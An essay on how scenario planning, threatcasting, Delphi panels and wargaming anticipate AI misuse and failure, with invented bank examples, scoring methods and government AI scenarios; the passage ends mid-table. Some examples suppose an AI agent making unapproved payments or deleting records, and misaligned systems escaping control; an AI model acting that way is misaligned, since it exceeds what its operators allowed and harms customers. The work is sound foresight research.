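# How well structured scenario methods anticipate AI misuse and failure

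## The four methods and what counts as anticipating a harm

Structured scenario methods are organised ways of imagining or estimating harms before they happen. Armies, oil companies and governments used them for decades before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). Work on AI risk now uses four of them: scenario planning, threatcasting, the Delphi method and red-team wargaming. How well they anticipate AI misuse and failure depends a good deal on what "anticipate" means, and people who use these methods often define it differently from people who distrust them.

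Misuse is harm caused by people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose. For example, a fraudster might use a system to imitate a woman's voice, then phone her father and ask for money. A failure mode is a way an AI system causes harm that nobody intended, through error, poor design or aims of its own. For example, a chatbot might invent a drug dose that a patient then takes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, makes much the same distinction between "malicious use" and "malfunctions". The malfunctions it covers range from fabricated facts and faulty code to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

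The difference between misuse and failure affects how analysts imagine each harm. Misuse involves a person with a motive, so an analyst can try to think like that person, who will change approach when defenders change theirs. Most failure modes involve no such person. Misuse scenarios also go out of date faster. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of other risks over five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly.

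### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a course of events that might happen, without claiming that it will. An example is a three-page story in which criminals use AI agents to empty thousands of bank accounts in one afternoon. A forecast is a statement about the future that is specific enough to be judged right or wrong. It often includes a probability, as in "There is a 15% chance that a court convicts someone of such a theft before 1 January 2030."

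In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) collected 77 published definitions of the term and counted the words in them. They found more agreement than is suggested by the field's complaints that "scenario" means whatever its user likes. Under the combined definition, a scenario is a story about a possible and plausible future, shaped by forces largely outside its users' control. It belongs to a set of stories that differ meaningfully from one another. "Possible" and "plausible" are among the most common words in the definitions, but "probable" is not in the top 26.

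That absence goes back to the method's origins. Herman Kahn, who wrote about nuclear war in the 1950s, took the word "scenario" from Hollywood, reportedly because it emphasized creating a story or myth more than forecasting. A document can still include both scenarios and forecasts. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration, alongside separate forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do.

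### The four methods

Scenario planning means describing several contrasting futures and testing plans against each. The oil company Shell developed the best-known version. The UK government has written five AI scenarios for 2030, ranging from a "slow burn" to a take-off, and wants departments to use them as a shared baseline, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*.

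Threatcasting means writing a story of a harm about ten years ahead, then working back to actions and warning signs, a step planners call backcasting. The actions, called gates, are those defenders could take to prevent or soften the harm. The warning signs, called flags, are events outside defenders' control which signal that the harm is nearer. Vanatta and Johnson described the method in *Threatcasting* (2018), after researchers at Arizona State University and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point had spent a year applying it to cyber conflict.

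In the Delphi method, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, with feedback on the group's answers between rounds. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* explains that anonymity is meant to limit groupthink and the influence of dominant personalities. One example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drew on 272 experts from around the world.

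In red-team wargaming, some players act as the adversary or the failing system, and others respond to them. A tabletop exercise is a related but simpler game in which players in assigned roles discuss how they would respond to an unfolding crisis.

Delphi, scenarios and much modern political gaming developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that did its early work for the US Air Force after 1945. RAND dates its development of Delphi and scenario analysis to the late 1950s and 1960s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's wargames, traces the first political-military simulations to rival teams of mathematicians and social scientists at RAND in the mid-1950s. The social scientists' version spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department. The U.S. Army War College's *Political Gaming* (1959) noted that some people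 questioned why grown men were playing such games when they had more serious work to do.

Threatcasting is the newest of the four methods, but Vanatta and Johnson built it partly from backcasting, scenario planning and Delphi. The four methods are therefore less independent than their names suggest, and when two of them identify the same harm, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

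Red-teaming a model is a different activity with nearly the same name. Testers attack an actual AI system, for instance with inputs designed to get round its safety restrictions, and record where it fails. The faults they find already exist, whereas a wargame records what people do when they play out a situation that has not happened. The shared name comes from defence and cyber security, where red-teaming was established before AI companies adopted it, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). Bengio and colleagues warn against reading too much into a test that finds no faults, because testers with little access or time often miss bugs.

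### What a risk register records

Organisations that take such work seriously usually record the results in a risk register. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition, a "record of information about identified risks". In practice, a register is a list with one row per risk and the same fields in every row. SaltyCloud's *Managing an IT Security Risk Register, 2025 Complete Guide* (2025) explains most of the fields below, following NIST's template; many registers add existing controls and a review date. The entry is an invented example for an imaginary bank.

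| Field | What goes in it | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The cause, the conditions that allow it, what it affects and the result | A fraudster clones a customer's voice, passes the telephone security check and empties the account |
| Likelihood | The chance that it happens within a set period | 20% within two years |
| Impact | The damage if it does happen | £400,000 |
| Exposure | Likelihood multiplied by impact | £80,000 |
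| Controls | Protections already in place | Daily limit on telephone transfers |
| Response | Mitigate, accept, avoid or transfer the risk, with a plan and its cost | Mitigate: replace voice checks by September, £50,000 |
| Owner | The person responsible | Head of fraud prevention |
| Status | How far the response has got | In progress |
| Review date | When the owner must look at the entry again | 1 March |

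The description field holds a small scenario, and the likelihood field holds a forecast. A method that produces good scenarios may be useless for forecasting, and vice versa.

Government registers often rate each risk by a reasonable worst-case scenario, the severe but plausible version of it. The UK's national register leaves out highly unlikely extremes, then places each scenario in one of five likelihood bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. The country's science and technology department also has a register for AI alone, which includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to Dan Jarvis's parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Elsewhere, the description of the risk is often the weakest part of a register. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could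 misuse their systems.

### Five meanings of success

Suppose the imaginary bank runs an exercise on AI harms. The exercise could succeed by naming a harm before it occurs, such as voice cloning before any fraudster tries it. Predicting when the harm will occur is a separate success. A warning that cloned voices will defeat telephone checks within two years is a poor guide to spending if they take ten, even if the warning describes the fraud well.

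Giving the harm a sound probability is a separate task. A single event rarely shows whether an estimate of 20% was sound, but a long record can, if about one in five of the harms rated at 20% happened.

An exercise might also help people spot early signs of a harm, which is the purpose of threatcasting's flags. The bank could decide in advance to watch the price of voice-cloning software and act when it falls below a set level, without having predicted the year the harm would occur.

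Finally, the exercise might leave people better prepared, even for a harm that nobody named. The UK government acknowledges that it cannot perfectly predict how risks will unfold, so it prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services, with stockpiles and response teams that are useful whatever the cause. An exercise can also prepare people by changing how they think. W. P. Davison recalled that in the RAND social scientists' game, people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to play the policymaker, and judged real decisions differently afterwards.

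An organization can easily gain one of these achievements without the others. A bank may have an excellent forecast and not act on it, or rehearse the wrong crisis and still discover that none of its staff have the regulator's phone number. The methods also aim at different achievements. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) lists estimating probabilities and dates among Delphi's common uses, along with setting priorities. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) claims other benefits for RAND's games: teaching, trying out strategies before they are used in real events, and finding problems to research.

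### Hits, misses and false alarms

Naming is the easiest of the five to count. A hit is a named harm that occurred by the deadline, a miss is a harm that occurred but was not named, and a false alarm is a named harm that did not occur by the deadline. Here is the imaginary bank's list of ten harms, drawn up at the start of year 1 with a deadline at the end of year 3.

| Named harm | What happened | Count |
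|---|---|---|
| Criminals send customers AI-written scam messages | Year 1 | Hit |
| The bank's chatbot misstates a fee | Year 1 | Hit |
| A cloned voice passes the telephone check | Year 2 | Hit |
| Staff paste customer data into an outside AI system | Year 3 | Hit |
| The lending model treats one group of applicants unfairly | Year 5 | False alarm |
| An AI agent makes a large payment that nobody approved | Did not happen | False alarm |
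| An AI agent deletes customer records | Did not happen | False alarm |
| Thieves copy the fraud-detection model | Did not happen | False alarm |
| A faked video of the chief executive starts a run on the bank | Did not happen | False alarm |
| AI trading programs crash the bank's share price | Did not happen | False alarm |

The bank suffered two other harms during the three years. Applicants used AI-forged payslips to get loans, and a supplier's faulty update to an AI model shut down the help line for a week. Neither harm was on the list, so both count as misses.

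The tally is four hits, six false alarms and two misses. The bank's risk team could say that it foresaw four of the six harms that occurred (67%), while a sceptical director could say that only four of its ten warnings came true (40%). Both figures are correct, and both are needed because the first leaves out the false alarms and the second leaves out the misses.

The 67% is also easy to improve. Suppose every harm the team can think of has a 20% chance of occurring within three years. A list of ten will then score two hits on average and a list of a hundred will score twenty, even though the team knows no more about which harms are coming. Vague wording also raises the number of hits. "Someone uses AI to commit fraud" is almost certain to come true, but it is little help to anyone deciding what to fix. A count of hits therefore means little without knowing how long the list was, how specific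 its entries were, and which of them were already happening when the team wrote it.

False alarms are hard to count because a warning can prevent the harm it predicts. The bank may have avoided a large unapproved payment by an AI agent because it read its own list and limited what agents could spend. The table would then record the exercise's best result as an error. To tell whether the harm was prevented or would never have happened, someone has to find out what the bank changed and whether similar banks that changed nothing had such payments.

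### Scoring a probability

Nor is a false alarm always a mistake. If the team thought the run on the bank had a 10% chance, it should expect such a thing not to happen nine times out of ten. A plain list cannot express this, but forecasts with probabilities can, and the usual way to mark them is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and what happened:

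Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] ÷ n

Here p is the probability the forecaster stated, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of forecasts. Scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which means the forecaster was completely certain and wrong every time. The following example uses forecasts for three of the bank's harms over the same three-year period.

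| Event by the end of year 3 | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written scam messages reach customers | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The lending model treats a group unfairly | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A faked video starts a run on the bank | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.38, and dividing by three gives a score of about 0.13. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% each time would have scored 0.25, and someone who treated all three named harms as certain would have scored 0.67. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the lending model, where the team leaned the wrong way. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, so a forecast of 90% there would have added 0.81 to the total by itself.

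Three forecasts are far too few to separate skill from luck. The score also gives every event the same weight, so a bank run counts as much as a scam message.

### Whether a scenario can be wrong

Many people who use scenarios would object to marking them this way. The scenario planner Kees van der Heijden, whom Spaniol and Rowland quote, calls scenarios "perception devices" and denies that they are "quasi-forecasts". Vanatta and Johnson write that foresight is no crystal ball. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) describes its worst-case scenarios as "not a prediction". On this view, a scenario is meant to change what people notice and how they plan, so it may succeed even if the future it describes never happens.

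Critics answer that a method cannot be trusted if no outcome can prove it wrong. If the imagined harm occurs, its users take credit, and if it does not, they say it was only a possibility. Political gaming met a related complaint early on. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) relays the charge that free-form games are unscientific because nobody can replicate them and they yield no tangible research results. It adds that the alternative, games with rigid rules, usually leaves players no way to explore a possibility that the designers did not think of.

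The disclaimer is fair if the user claims only to have prepared people. Evidence could still count against that claim, for instance if teams that had been through an exercise handled a real incident no better than teams that had not. The disclaimer is no longer fair when someone cites a scenario that came true as proof that the method works, because anyone who counts the method's hits should also report its misses and false alarms.

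Some users of these methods both deny and claim predictive power. Vanatta and Johnson say threatcasting does not predict the future, yet they credit it with "an ability to anticipate future threats". The UK's national risk register goes further by assigning a likelihood to every scenario. It gives a future pandemic a 5–25% chance within five years, which is a forecast despite the disclaimers. The register lists 87 standalone risks, so someone could eventually compare its likelihoods with what happened.

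## Scenario planning as preparation for several futures

Scenario planners believe that nobody can predict the future well enough to rely on a single forecast, so they look for plans that would work in several possible futures. Pierre Wack, who directed scenario planning at Shell in the 1970s, made the classic case for this approach in *Scenarios* (1985). He argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Most are based on the assumption that the future will resemble the present, so they fail when conditions change, which is when a warning would be most useful. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

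Wack thought better forecasting was not the solution because too many forces work against getting the forecast right. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) similarly argues that more data can sharpen an estimate of a risk, but that under deep uncertainty people do not even know the range of possible outcomes.

Wack thought parts of the future were predictable, so he looked for "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to arrive. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days after that. A good set of scenarios includes these elements in every story as forecasts and varies the rest.

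### Kahn, Wack and the 1973 oil shock

Scenario planning began with planning for nuclear war. *The Scenario Planning Paradox* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) reports that the US Air Force gave Herman Kahn, then at RAND, a blank cheque to find ways to improve the country's defences against the Soviet Union. Kahn thought human societies were too complicated for scientific generalisation, so he developed his approach through planning practice. In 1967 he and a co-author published *The Year 2000*, which contained scenarios as well as a list of likely inventions that researchers later scored.

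That same year Wack and his Shell colleague Ted Newland joined an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, describes the two scenarios the exercise produced. In one, trade was free and growth was steady. In the other, which Kahn's group named the "world of internal contradictions", governments intervened heavily, oil supplies tightened and the big oil companies declined.

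Shell was then planning with a computerised system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. In September 1972 Wack's team showed top managers two families of scenarios. In one, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when the exporting countries were due to renegotiate their price agreement with the oil companies. The team had developed this scenario by asking what each exporting government would want. It compared the countries' reserves with their ability to spend oil income at home, and found that no country had both large reserves and a large capacity to spend. Saudi Arabia, for instance, would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground.

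In the other family of scenarios, oil supply continued to meet demand. Wack's team included these scenarios to show managers how much would have to go right for their comfortable assumptions to hold. The "three miracles" scenario, for example, required huge discoveries in every oil region at once, exporters happy to drain their reserves, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity.

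Shell's managers enjoyed the scenario presentations, but over the following months no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on them. Wack concluded that a good document was useless unless it changed how managers saw the world. His 1973 scenarios, which preceded that October's oil embargo, therefore treated an oil disruption as certain and left open only its date, its size and people's reactions.

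Shell's planners foresaw that exporters would hold back production, that prices would jump and that oil companies would lose their concessions. They were off by roughly two years, and Wack admits that they did not know how high prices would go. By the standards set out earlier, they identified the harm but not its timing. Wack argues that the preparation still helped, because Shell gave its national companies more freedom to make decisions and so adjusted faster to the turbulence.

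Most of this account comes from Wack himself, writing twelve years later, and *Ghost in a Shell* treats the story as partly myth. Others also saw trouble coming. A BP study foresaw that the exporters' cartel, OPEC, would constrain supply, and President Nixon acknowledged a coming fuel shortage in 1972. The archives contain almost nothing on the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels. Shell's planners did not use scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide until the late 1980s, though they did study environmentalists as a source of protest and regulation. A company looking for threats to itself can easily overlook the harm it does to others, and an AI company could make the same mistake.

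### The procedure, worked through for a bank

Most scenario planners now use a workshop method called intuitive logics, which developed from Shell's. Published versions have six to fourteen steps, according to *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios* (Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire, 2017). The popular version, with two axes and four stories, spread after Peter Schwartz described it in the appendix to a 1991 book. The imaginary bank that listed ten AI harms could try this version instead.

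The team first agrees on a focal question. In *Scenario planning*, Oliver (2023) draws on 16 years of running such workshops and advises choosing the question's first word carefully, because "what" leads people to gather information, "should" invites opinions and "how" pushes them towards action. The bank asks, "How can we protect our customers from harm involving AI until the end of 2030?"

Next, the team lists driving forces, which are the political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal changes that could affect the answer. Participants draw arrows from causes to effects, group linked forces into clusters, and rate each cluster for impact and uncertainty. The ratings below are invented for the bank example and are out of five.

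| Cluster of forces | Impact | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| How fast AI capability grows | 5 | 5 |
| How openly developers release their models | 5 | 4 |
| How far customers let AI agents handle their money | 4 | 3 |
| Whether the law makes banks repay fraud victims | 4 | 2 |
| Bias in the credit records that lending models learn from | 4 | 1 |

The top two clusters become the axes, and each axis needs two ends that are far apart but still plausible. For capability, the team could start from figures GO-Science cites from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Leading models could complete software tasks of roughly 4 minutes with about a 50% success rate in March 2024, and tasks of 12 hours at the same rate in February 2026. At the slow end of the bank's axis, this growth soon stalls, and at the fast end, agents do months of work unaided by 2030. The other axis runs from closed release,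 where developers keep their best models behind services they can monitor, to open release, where anyone can download a model nearly as good and remove its safety restrictions.

Crossing the axes gives four futures. The team names each one and writes a story explaining how the world got there. It leaves the bank out of the stories because they are meant to describe the surroundings in which the bank will have to operate.

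| Story | Capability | Release | Harm that comes into view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Slow | Closed | Every bank rents the same model, and one faulty update shuts down help lines across the country |
| Cheap forgeries | Slow | Open | Petty criminals clone voices and forge payslips in bulk |
| Trusted agents | Fast | Closed | The bank lets an AI agent run payments, and it moves a large sum that nobody approved |
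| Open season | Fast | Open | Criminals use agents to find flaws in the bank's software and empty thousands of accounts |

The bank's original list missed the faulty update and the forged payslips. People brainstorming about AI tend to think of dramatic harms, whereas a team that has to describe a future in which change is slow has a reason to consider duller ones.

The team then tests its plans against each story.

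| Plan | Few suppliers | Cheap forgeries | Trusted agents | Open season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy software that detects cloned voices | No help | Helps | No help | No help |
| Keep a second AI supplier on standby | Helps | No help | Helps | No help |
| Cap transfers, with only a person able to lift the cap | No help | Helps | Helps | Helps |

A bank that had simply forecast more voice fraud might have bought the detection software, which helps in only one of the four futures. The cap helps in three, and adding the second supplier covers all four.

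Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* that this kind of scoring is crude because it ignores trade-offs between objectives. The cap, for example, might infuriate customers who are buying a house. One refinement is to calculate each plan's regret, the gap between its result in a given scenario and the best result any plan achieves there. If the cap saves £3 million in a scenario where the best plan would have saved £5 million, its regret is £2 million. A cautious bank could choose the plan whose largest regret across all scenarios is smallest.

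The last step is to choose warning signs for each scenario, which someone then has to check regularly. For "Open season", the bank might watch for a downloadable model that matches the best closed model within three months of the closed model's release. For "Few suppliers", it might watch for two years in which new models barely improve.

None of the four stories includes a lending model that treats one group of applicants unfairly, though this harm was on the bank's original list. It could happen in any of the four futures because it requires neither faster progress nor open release. The team rated biased credit records high for impact but low for uncertainty, so it didn't use them as an axis. A careful team would write them into every story as a predetermined element, but nothing in the grid prompts it to.

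### Government scenarios for AI

The UK government's AI scenarios use more than two axes. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) identifies five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. GO-Science produced its first set of scenarios quickly, for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, after consulting more than 70 experts.

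Five uncertainties with two extremes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. GO-Science used morphological analysis to narrow these down, checking every outcome against every other and discarding inconsistent combinations. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The final scenarios have scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | AI Disappoints |
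|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Openness of access | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Extent of use | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperation between countries | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The bank's grid, which lacks the extra axes, would put "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" in the same corner, since both combine high capability with tightly held models. In the first, safe but narrow systems start to take people's jobs and the public turns against the systems. In the second, a system spreads through the economy although it may be too general for anyone to test in all its uses. A government would need a different plan for each.

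GO-Science left UK policy out of the scenarios so that departments could test their own ideas against them. It also deliberately left out any largely benign future, so the gloom of the scenarios is weak evidence of what GO-Science expected. GO-Science did not publish the full report until April 2025.

In June 2026 GO-Science published a new set of scenarios. It kept broadly the same uncertainties but separated job losses from adoption, bringing the total to six. In the new scenarios, AI progress slows, continues or takes off. Progress slows in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", but security measures contain most harms in "Slow Burn" and struggle to contain many of them in "Open Frontier". In "Take-Off", developers neglect safety as they race one another, and misaligned systems, which do not act as intended, pose severe risks.

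GO-Science declines to estimate how likely each scenario is, but its key findings include several forecasts, such as that AI capabilities will keep increasing and that a few companies will probably still dominate the most advanced AI in 2030. The new set also shows how quickly scenarios can become outdated. "AI Disappoints", one of the five earlier scenarios for 2030, described progress slower than many had expected, but less than three years later, in 2026, GO-Science wrote that capabilities had advanced dramatically.

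Other governments have tried the method on AI. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted.

### What two axes leave out

The bank's missing harm illustrates a general objection to the four-story version, that two axes hide whatever does not vary along them. Wack ran into a related problem in his first trial, at Shell's French company. He crossed the availability of natural gas with the question of whether France would liberalise its oil market, which gave four scenarios in a format much like the one many workshops now teach. He found that combining obvious uncertainties led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting" strategies. He came to see such scenarios as a first step towards understanding a problem, but of little use for making decisions, and moved on from the format.

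The choice of axes can also be biased. Rowe and colleagues warn that participants pick forces that reflect their recent experiences, which produces scenarios that are easy to imagine and unsurprising. They also cite the management scholar Henry Mintzberg's complaint that managers may then wait for one of the futures they expect and fail to notice anything else. Watching for warning signs can make this worse, because several routes may lead to the same future. For example, a bank that watches for powerful downloadable models could miss criminals who steal a closed one.

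Rowe and colleagues instead propose a method called "backwards logic". A team starts with its organisation's objectives and imagines extreme success and extreme failure at each. It traces what could cause each extreme, looks for a second route to the same result, and asks whether the result could be even more extreme. The team then uses the earliest events in each chain of causes as warning signs.

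If the bank counts fair lending among its objectives, it can use this method to find the missing harm almost at once. Extreme failure would be a court ruling that the bank had wrongly refused thousands of applicants from one group. A model trained on biased records could lead to that ruling, and a widening gap in refusal rates would be an early sign. But the method depends on the list of objectives. If Shell's planners had used it in 1972 with profit and market share as objectives, they could still have left out the climate.

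Rowe and colleagues describe a trial at a British university in which participants imagined a heavy financial loss. They first traced it to a poor teaching rating and a fall in overseas students. Asked for another route, they proposed a snap election and a new government that abolished tuition fees without fully replacing the money. They realised this could bankrupt many universities and decided that universities should start lobbying the opposition. The second question produced new ideas, but without a comparison group the trial cannot show that the method beats an ordinary workshop. Participants may also have come to believe their story too readily.

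Wright and colleagues review other repairs to the method. One group can attack another's story. Outsiders can rate the same forces that insiders rated, and any force the outsiders rate much higher counts as a blind spot. Participants can also play the parts of powerful people who might change the course of events. These additions take time, and the senior decision-makers whose views the method is supposed to change are often too busy to attend even the basic workshop.

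### Practice ahead of theory

A broader objection is that scenario planning spread long before anyone had a good explanation of why it should work, or good evidence that it does. In 2001 one reviewer described the field as "methodological chaos", and in 2002 another called the state of its theory "dismal". Spaniol and Rowland show that scholars have repeated both complaints ever since, usually to introduce a theory or classification of their own. The field has borrowed ideas from evolution, complexity science and Zen, and each new classification is meant to reduce the chaos but adds to it.

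Spaniol and Rowland say the field could either accept its variety as a strength, or stop adding to it and test which theories and methods work. They do not choose between the two. Testing would be far more useful to anyone deciding how to look for AI harms, because variety does not show which version of the method finds more of them. But most scenario work belongs to the client who paid for it and never goes through peer review. Much of the published evidence comes from people who sell or promote the method, and experiments are rare.

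The field now has a reasonable theoretical defence for leaving out probabilities. Wright and colleagues draw it from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who argued that decision-makers can never list every possible future. Probabilities across a full set of mutually exclusive futures must add up to 100%, so anyone who gives four futures 25% each has to revise those figures when a fifth comes to mind. Shackle proposed judging how hard each future is to believe instead. These don't have to add up to a fixed total, so adding a future need not change the earlier judgements. Planners can therefore coherently prepare for several extremes without claiming that their list is complete, but this doesn't guarantee that a workshop will think of the right ones.

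Some practitioners think the demand for theory is misplaced. Oliver argues that a method should be judged by whether it helps an organisation solve its problem. He built his own workshops around a little-known Harvard teaching note that has never been peer reviewed. Usefulness is a fair test, but Oliver is largely judging his own workshops. Many of the British broadcasting executives he surveyed said they used scenario planning, but they were less satisfied with it than with other tools, such as ordinary strategic planning.

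## Threatcasting and working back from an imagined harm

Threatcasters start with one invented person in a future world on the day something goes wrong, whereas scenario planners start with large forces, such as the pace of AI progress, and ask what kind of world they might produce. Threatcasting dates from 2007, when the futurist Brian David Johnson adapted it from a process he used to imagine what people would want from future technology products. He and Natalie Vanatta, a US Army cyber officer and mathematician, later applied it to military problems.

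### The case for a story about one person

In *What the Heck Is Threatcasting?*, Johnson and Vanatta tell the story of Harriet Downs, who works on AI trading software at Goldman Sachs in 2027. A stranger on the train to London shows her a compromising video of herself. He wants her to add code that will make the bank's AI sell millions of shares at once, so his friends can profit from the brief crash.

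Johnson and Vanatta argue that managers rarely spend money now on a harm that may never happen, but that a vivid account of the harm makes the spending feel more pressing. A human resources manager who reads about Harriet might realise that staff need a safe way to report a crime. However, a vivid account can make a harm feel pressing even if it is unlikely.

A story about one person can also reveal effects that don't appear in a trend line. A chart of the falling price of AI surveillance, for example, would not show that a bank's weak point could be a well-paid programmer with a happy family.

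Johnson and Vanatta consider scenario planning necessary but insufficient. They say it lacks detail, assumes that only two forces matter and gives an organisation no clear actions to take. These criticisms are fair for some workshops that produce four scenarios, but GO-Science used five uncertainties, and a team can test its plans against any set of scenarios.

Threatcasting's best example of a story leading to action comes from the technology company Cisco. In *Two Days After Tuesday*, a story based on a threatcasting workshop, terrorists make smart refrigerators order huge amounts of fresh food. The orders clog the supply chain, and the terrorists smuggle a radioactive bomb into New York. Cisco gave the story to a group of large companies at a two-day meeting in 2017, where they developed five ideas and funded four of them on the spot. The companies had come to develop ideas of this kind,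 though, so the funding does not show how much the story added.

Johnson and Vanatta accept that a group cannot threatcast a harm that none of its members can imagine. They doubt that a session in 1935 would have foreseen the atomic bombs of 1945. In their 2018 note, Vanatta and Johnson repeat the doubt but say that threatcasting could have come closer than most methods. But *The New Dogs of War* (Johnson, Vanatta and colleagues, 2017) mentions that H. G. Wells had published a novel about atomic weapons in 1914, so perhaps a 1935 session could have foreseen the bombs if just one participant had read it.

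### The four phases

Before a workshop, the organisers ask senior leaders and outside thinkers what worries them most and what everyone else is neglecting. They use the answers to choose a few themes, then find experts and participants. In *Thinking Like a Futurist*, a doctoral dissertation on threatcasting, Brown (2021) considers this preparation as important as the later stages, because these people supply all the material the analysts work with.

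The first phase is research synthesis. Participants watch experts' talks, usually 10 to 15 minutes long, and then split into groups of three or four so that everyone can speak. The groups pick out important points and discuss what each would mean for the future, whether that is good or bad, and what anyone should do about it. This produces a numbered list of points for each expert.

In the second phase, futurecasting, each group writes its story. It rolls a 20-sided die to choose one point from each expert's list, because people who choose for themselves tend to pick easy points that fit what they already expect. The group invents a person with a family, a home and a job, and describes how the harm reaches that person. It then looks at the same event from the adversary's side and asks what the obstacles were, what technology and training the attack required, and who had to help. Moderators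 challenge anything that seems implausible.

Vanatta and Johnson chose to set the story ten years ahead because most governments, chief executives, bosses and current projects don't last that long, which frees participants from their attachment to the present. They think that if the story were set much later, only science fiction would seem to make sense. Ten years also filled a gap between the Army's operational planning and its long-term studies.

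These reasons have little to do with how fast technology changes. AI may change so much in ten years that the details of a story stop making sense. One of GO-Science's AI scenarios looked dated in less than three years.

In the third phase, backcasting, the group works back from the harm to find gates for defenders to act on and flags for them to watch for. A flag should be hard to reverse, so that its appearance makes the imagined future harder to avoid. The group also sets milestones for the first four years and the next four. Groups usually repeat the second and third phases three or four times, with new rolls of the die.

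The fourth phase, post-analysis, begins after the participants leave. A small team looks for patterns across the stories, does more research and writes a report with recommendations.

### Threatcasting West, May 2017

On 1 and 2 May 2017, 47 people met at Arizona State University to imagine how adversaries might use AI as a weapon by 2027. They included staff from the US Secret Service, several Army commands, Intel, Lockheed Martin and Capital One, along with academics and military cadets, according to Threatcasting Lab's *Threatcasting West, 2017* (2017).

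The workshop included six expert talks. The anthropologist Genevieve Bell imagined interviewing an AI as she would a person, and Sam Harris asked in a TED talk whether people could build AI without losing control of it. The other speakers covered intelligence gathering, economics and the use of AI in industry. Vanatta, who also helped run the project, gave the last talk, which summarized interviews with other experts.

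Participants drew 90 points from six talks, with between 10 and 20 from each. Taking one point from each talk gives about 9.4 million combinations (19 × 15 × 10 × 15 × 11 × 20). The groups wrote 22 stories, which can cover only a tiny part of that range, although rolling the die may push people away from their favourite subjects. The number of stories about a harm also doesn't show how likely that harm is.

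Group 1214 wrote one of these stories on the second day. Its workbook allowed five minutes for rolling the die, then 15 each for the person, the event and the adversary. The inputs the group rolled included an unregulated race to build the first super-intelligent AI, the growing danger to people with security clearances, and a society of separatists who reject digital life. The separatists seem to have inspired the title, "Revenge of the Luddites", but do not appear in the story. Random inputs may therefore steer a group less than the procedure suggests.

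Another roll decided whether the adversary would be a criminal organisation or a state, and the group got a state. The workbook had no option for a harm without an adversary, so it suits misuse much better than failure modes. Some groups described failures anyway. The published version of "A Hole in the Heart" names no attacker. In it, a Nigerian mother whose baby has died of sickle cell disease discovers a flaw in the AI doctors that everyone trusts.

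Group 1214's main character is Gill Bates, a technology billionaire whose AI makes a city's electricity supply more efficient. In 2024 he moves his American research team to a small, rich country in the Middle East, where a childhood friend runs a university. By 2027 the country has secretly put the AI in charge of a robot army.

The army attacks a neighbour's electricity grid at the points where the damage will be greatest. Gill's researchers had studied the grids of all the neighbouring countries to help the AI learn, and they now wonder which country will be next. Gill finds out that his friend has been passing the technology to the government and asks the United States for help.

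The story becomes more useful when the group considers what the adversary needed. The country had money but lacked experts in AI and robotics, so it had to attract Gill's team. It also needed a manufacturer that would keep quiet, since "if they build tanks without seats it may raise alarms". A general warning about military AI would probably not include this detail.

The group then worked back from 2027 and wrote down three gates and three flags.

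| Type | What the group wrote, in brief | Who it named as responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Identify AI technologies that could also serve as weapons | US government, other countries and researchers |
| Gate | Secure national infrastructure and have backups for critical systems | Governments |
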